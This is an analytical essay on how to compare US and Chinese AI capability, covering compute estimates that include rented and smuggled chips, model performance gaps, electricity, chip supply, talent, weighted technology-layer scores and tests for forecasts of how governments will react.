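Customs records show fairly well where AI chips have gone. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a set of dated summaries, estimated in October 2026 that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself.

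Some analysts measure compute in gigawatts of electricity instead. A forecast on the website Europe 2031 puts China's share at about 11 per cent in gigawatts. The two measures are close now, but they will diverge as China installs more of its own chips. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a Rhodium Group study by Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), reports that Huawei's flagship system needs 2.5 times as much electricity as Nvidia's GB200 system for the same computing power. Measured by electricity, a million H100e of Huawei systems would look like 2.5 million H100e of Nvidia's.

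The number of data centres is a poor measure of a country's AI compute. The United States has 5,427, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI, but this count treats large and small sites alike. Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Measuring compute in H100 equivalents (H100e) is better, but it still misses part of the growth because the unit is based on 8-bit compute. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold in a year, while its capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold.

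Old figures are especially misleading when compute grows this quickly. Stanford HAI gives a world total of 17.1 million H100e, close to Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025, and finds that the total grows 3.3-fold a year. At that rate it would have reached about 44 million by October 2026, when the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated that China had 4.6 million, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews. China's share would then be about 10 per cent, whereas dividing by the older total gives 27 per cent.

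### Chips owned and chips within reach

IFP's figure of 4.6 million H100e for China includes about 1 million that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Smuggled chips account for about another 0.9 million, a fifth of the total, according to IFP figures in the Hindustan Times. Without these two sources, China would have about 2.7 million, close to the 2.6 million implied by its official total for the end of September. An analyst who used the official total would miss roughly two-fifths of the compute that Chinese developers can use, and might conclude that the American remote-access rule of November 2026 hardly mattered.

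Before that rule appeared, IFP expected China's total to reach 8.8 million by the end of 2027, with 2.8 million of it rented. The rule therefore threatens almost a third of China's expected compute.

Estimates of how much compute China rents are still unstable. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts it at about a fifth of China's supply in November. ChinaTalk's April estimate was more than a third, and the difference comes at least partly from a new method. Rented chips sit in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones, so they account for a third of the compute that can train the most advanced models, or about 1.2 million H100e. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, suggesting that four Chinese laboratories trained six leading models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The laboratories could only have rented these chips or bought them from smugglers.

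Smuggling is harder to measure because the people involved hide it. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) started from indictments and press investigations, which account for nearly 300,000 H100e by the end of 2025. Allowing for undetected shipments, it estimated a total between 290,000 and 1.6 million, with a median of 660,000. Trade records also hint at smuggling, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

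### The national total and the largest project

The seven-to-one American advantage in compute is a ratio of national totals, but individual developers build the models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100e in December 2025, Google DeepMind 1.58 million and Anthropic 1.19 million. China then had about 1.9 million in total, if Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling is right. If the Chinese government had pooled every chip in the country, its project could have had slightly more compute than OpenAI. A project with half of those chips, as in the scenario *AI 2027*, would have had less than Anthropic.

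No Chinese developer had close to the national total, and pooling the chips would have taken them away from their existing customers. American compute is divided too. The five largest American developers were using about 6.1 million H100e, a little over a third of the world total, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most AI chips are probably used for other work.

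A Chinese company that matches one American model has not shown that China can match American compute. Lennart Heim argues in ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* that export controls affect a whole industry more than any single training run. A country with fewer chips can still build a good model, but it can't run as many experiments or serve as many customers.

### Announced and working capacity

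TRG Datacenters' *The World’s Top AI Superpowers in 2025* gives the United States 39.7 million H100e, more than twice Stanford HAI's total for the world. A similar ranking on Voronoi, a site for data graphics, puts the United Arab Emirates second, with more than 23 million H100e from about 188,000 chips. Each chip would have to be as powerful as 120 H100s. The rankings almost certainly include data centres that companies had announced but not built.

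China has only 400,000 H100e in the same ranking, probably because little is known about Chinese projects. The Federal Reserve (2026) left China out of its chart of planned AI clusters for lack of information, and treated the Chinese clusters it could verify as a lower bound. Adding announced capacity to a comparison therefore favours countries whose companies publicise their plans.

### How many months behind?

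Analysts can express the gap between Chinese and American models in months by finding when an American model first reached the best Chinese model's score. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that, across dozens of tests, the best Chinese models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier. IFP reports the same figure.

Some lower estimates compare open models with closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that in September Mozilla estimated a gap of 4.4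 months between open and closed models. The gap between open and closed models is not quite the gap between China and the United States, since both countries have both kinds.

The choice of tests also matters. Moonshot's Kimi K3 debuted at the top of a popular coding leaderboard in July. By November its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* attributes that difference partly to better American models and partly to a change in the index's method.

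Even on the same test, the estimated gap in months between two models depends on whose rate of progress the analyst uses. Mozilla found that the length of task a model can complete half the time doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. If the best closed model can handle ten-hour tasks and the best open one six-hour tasks, then at the closed models' rate, the leader was at six hours about four months ago. At the open models' rate, the follower will reach ten hours in a little under three months. Both figures are correct, but the first measures how far behind the follower is now, and the second measures how long it will take to reach the leader's present level.

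The gap also shrinks when a strong Chinese model comes out, then grows until the next one. Since 2023 it has varied between three and 14 months, according to Goujon and colleagues' reading of Epoch AI's index.

A percentage gap between models' scores is a poor measure of how much time separates two countries. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports a 2.7 per cent difference between American and Chinese models on Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026) gives the scores as 1,503 and 1,464. Under the chess-style formula that such rankings use, this 39-point lead means that people prefer the American model's answer about 56 per cent of the time. The 2.7 per cent figure depends on the scale's arbitrary starting point, and if every score were 1,000 points lower, the same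 lead would be about 8 per cent.

All of these estimates leave out models that developers have not released publicly. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected organisations, so a comparison of public models would have missed the strongest model Anthropic had announced. If American developers held every model back for four months and Chinese developers released theirs immediately, a true American lead of 6.5 months would look like 2.5 months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that longer delays would still preserve the real American lead, because Chinese developers would have older models to learn from.

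ChinaTalk also estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind, instead of six or seven, if it could not follow American developers. According to Heffernan, IFP reached a similar figure from its estimate that the US has about 16 times as much training compute as China. Sixteen is four doublings, so a 13-month lead implies that the frontier's effective compute, which counts better training methods as well as more chips, doubles about every three months. On these estimates, distillation closes about half of the gap. The 16-fold advantage is more than twice the ratio in Epoch AI's shipment data because it covers training compute. Some accounts wrongly present it as the American advantage in all AI compute.

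The shorter gap is the right one for judging what China can do now. The longer gap is a better guide to what might happen if Washington cut off access to American models, but it is more speculative.

### Electricity, chips and people

China looks strongest in a comparison based only on electricity. Goujon and colleagues expect it to have enough spare power by 2030 for 280 gigawatts of data centres with American chips, more than double the American figure. With less efficient Chinese chips, the same electricity would provide only as much compute as about 110 gigawatts of data centres with American chips. That would still be enough to match American compute, so electricity is unlikely to hold China back.

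Chips are the tighter limit. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an IFP estimate that Huawei will produce 1 to 2 per cent as much advanced AI compute as the United States in 2026. Goujon and colleagues think China could make enough processors for 1.2 million to more than 6 million Huawei chips in 2027, depending on how many are usable and how much factory capacity goes to AI. But each finished chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which the United States has banned companies from selling to China. The Chinese memory maker CXMT has begun making it, but only a fifth of its output is usable, according to the Hindustan Times.

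Government policy can change these forecasts quickly. The Institute for Progress calculated that unrestricted exports of Nvidia's H200 would cut the American advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, depending on Chinese demand and how buyers used the chips. Washington then agreed to allow sales, but China effectively blocked the imports to help its own chipmakers.

Comparisons of talent often confuse where researchers come from with where they work. More than half of the world's top AI researchers, measured by papers at a leading conference, are of Chinese origin, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. But many of them work in the United States, where they made up 35.7 per cent of top researchers in 2025, according to Qian. At the end of that year, DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff.

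Arrivals and departures of researchers can also support different conclusions about a country's position. The Next Web reports that the movement of AI talent to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017. Yet most researchers of Chinese origin who were already there have stayed. The fall in arrivals suggests a weaker American position in ten years, while the low rate of departure suggests a strong one today. Compute also affects talent. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has told investors that China's shortage of talent stems partly from its shortage of compute, since researchers want to run experiments.

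### Spread through the economy, and each state's goal

A comparison limited to frontier models would miss Beijing's effort to spread AI through the economy and into physical machines, which Kyle Chan described to a US House committee in April 2026. China installs nine times as many industrial robots as the United States. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that AI in Chinese factories will produce data that improve later models, an advantage that chip controls do little to prevent.

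Adoption is also hard to measure. Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads in 2025 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and American ones for 31 per cent, according to Goujon and colleagues. But a download does not show that anyone uses the model, and companies can switch models easily. American companies are ahead in revenue, since China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together.

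Analysts should therefore judge each country against its own goal as well as a common one. An analyst would learn very little about progress towards Beijing's 2027 target for the use of AI devices and agents from the release of a frontier model in Hangzhou. But not everyone in China shares the official goal. In July 2026 Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, told his staff that the company was still committed to AGI.

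### How the weights decide the winner

Goujon and colleagues compare the two countries across eight layers of technology, from raw materials to applications. They score each layer from 0 to 4, mainly by a country's share of world supply, so a country that made the entire supply would score 4. The column for allies covers the other G7 countries, the rest of the European Union, South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Australia, Mexico and Israel.

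| Layer | United States | Allies | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Energy | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Semiconductors | 0.7 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| AI models | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| Connectivity | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Connected devices | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| Applications and services | 2.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The United States leads in cloud infrastructure and applications, its allies lead in semiconductors and, narrowly, in connectivity, and China leads in everything else. China leads in AI models even though its best models are months behind, because the score for models combines performance with downloads of open-weight models, and China is ahead in downloads.

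If all eight layers count equally, China averages 1.74 and the United States 1.31. If only semiconductors, cloud infrastructure and models count, the United States leads by 2.10 to 1.40. It takes the lead once those three layers make up more than about 61 per cent of the total weight. With equal weights, adding the allies' scores to the American ones gives 2.15, which also puts China second. An analyst can therefore rank either country first using the same data, by changing the weights or by deciding whether Taiwan's chip factories count as an American strength.

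### Testing forecasts of reactions

A forecast of how governments will respond can favour one side even if all its numbers are right, so it needs further checks. One is to describe both governments' acts in the same words. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models, and in October China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on the most advanced Chinese ones. Both claimed the right to keep their countries' best models from foreigners. A writer who calls the US ban a safety measure and the Chinese proposal a grab for power has judged China the aggressor before comparing the two.

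A forecaster should also consider the same responses for both countries. China can use denial too, though it is usually treated as an American option. China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals and produces about 79 per cent of the world's germanium, which is essential for the fibre-optic cables in data centres. In October 2025 it announced that magnets made anywhere would need a Chinese licence if they contained even small amounts of certain Chinese rare earths, though it then postponed the rule for a year. Acquisition is an option for the United States as well as China, and CNAS has advised Washington to prepare to steal AGI technology if China develops it first.

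American companies publish their spending every quarter, so Beijing can follow much of the American build-up from public accounts. Washington has less information about China's. ChinaTalk argues that American officials cannot know how China uses compute without seeing into cloud providers' operations, and calls for those providers to check who their customers are. If the remote-access rule pushes Chinese developers towards smuggled chips, American officials may know less about those developers than before.

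A fair comparison needs separate evidence of capacity and intention. Zhipu wants to build AGI but lacks the compute, while the United States has enough compute for an enormous national project but has not started one. A forecast that inferred plans from compute would be wrong about both.

Finally, a forecast needs a probability and a date, or nobody can tell whether it was right. "China would respond by pooling its laboratories" can never be proved wrong, because the response could still come later. A better forecast would be "If Washington merges its two largest AI developers by the end of 2027, there is a 25 per cent chance that Beijing will order at least three Chinese developers to train a joint model within a year." The forecaster can then swap the countries and estimate the probability again. If the second probability is very different, there should be a reason, such as the US president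 having less power over companies than Beijing does.

The table applies these tests to four of the best-known forecasts.

| Test | *AI 2027* | *Superintelligence Strategy* | RAND's game model | Anthropic's *2028* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same words for both | Mostly | Yes: any state's bid invites sabotage | Yes: the countries are identical | No: Chinese copying is an "attack", American denial closes "loopholes" |
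| Same range of responses | Partly: China merges its laboratories early, the United States in one ending | Yes: every state has the same ladder | Yes, but only two choices | No: the outcome depends on Washington's choice |
| What each side knows | Yes: spies, detection and delays | Partly: assumes that large projects are visible | Yes: both have the same information | Very little |
| Capacity apart from intention | Partly: detailed chip counts, but no event that changes the Chinese leader's mind | Very little: capacity is itself the threat | Yes: the chance of winning and its value are separate | Partly: estimates the lead but takes Beijing's aims as given |
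| Probability and date | Dates only | Neither | A chance of AGI in each round, but no dates | Date only |

Passing more of these tests doesn't make a forecast more accurate. RAND's model passes several of them only because its two countries are identical. *AI 2027* treats the two countries differently partly on purpose. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* explains that the group assumed China would centralise almost all of its compute and the United States hardly any, to avoid exaggerating the American lead. This is a reasonable way to estimate compute, but it takes a disputed prediction about Chinese politics as given.

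### Does a full list make comparison impossible?

Analysts probably cannot fill in every item on this list. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* notes that governments and companies have little reason to reveal their progress or problems, and that analysts are unsure which factors matter most. They will therefore have to compare strategies using incomplete information.

Most questions about national AI strategies require comparing only a few items. To judge whether China could train a model as large as the biggest American one next year, an analyst needs to know how much suitable compute Chinese developers can reach, how much of it one project could use, and how much memory Chinese chipmakers can get. Raw materials and the number of chatbot users hardly matter. If the question is which country's factories will gain more from AI by 2035, devices, networks and cheap models matter much more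 than an unreleased American model. To forecast how Beijing would react to an American merger, the most important things to know are what Chinese leaders would see, what they want and which responses are open to them.

The analyst should choose the question and the weights before looking at the scores, and then report how much the weights would have to change for a different strategy to rank first. Otherwise the analyst can easily pick the question that gives the preferred answer.

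Missing data can be handled in a similar way, by checking whether the answer changes across the plausible range. Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips puts China's total at the end of 2025 between about 1.5 million and 2.8 million H100e. Even the higher figure is only about 16 per cent of the world total, so the uncertainty doesn't change which country had more compute. It does affect whether a fully pooled Chinese project could have had more compute than OpenAI, which was using about 1.74 million H100e.
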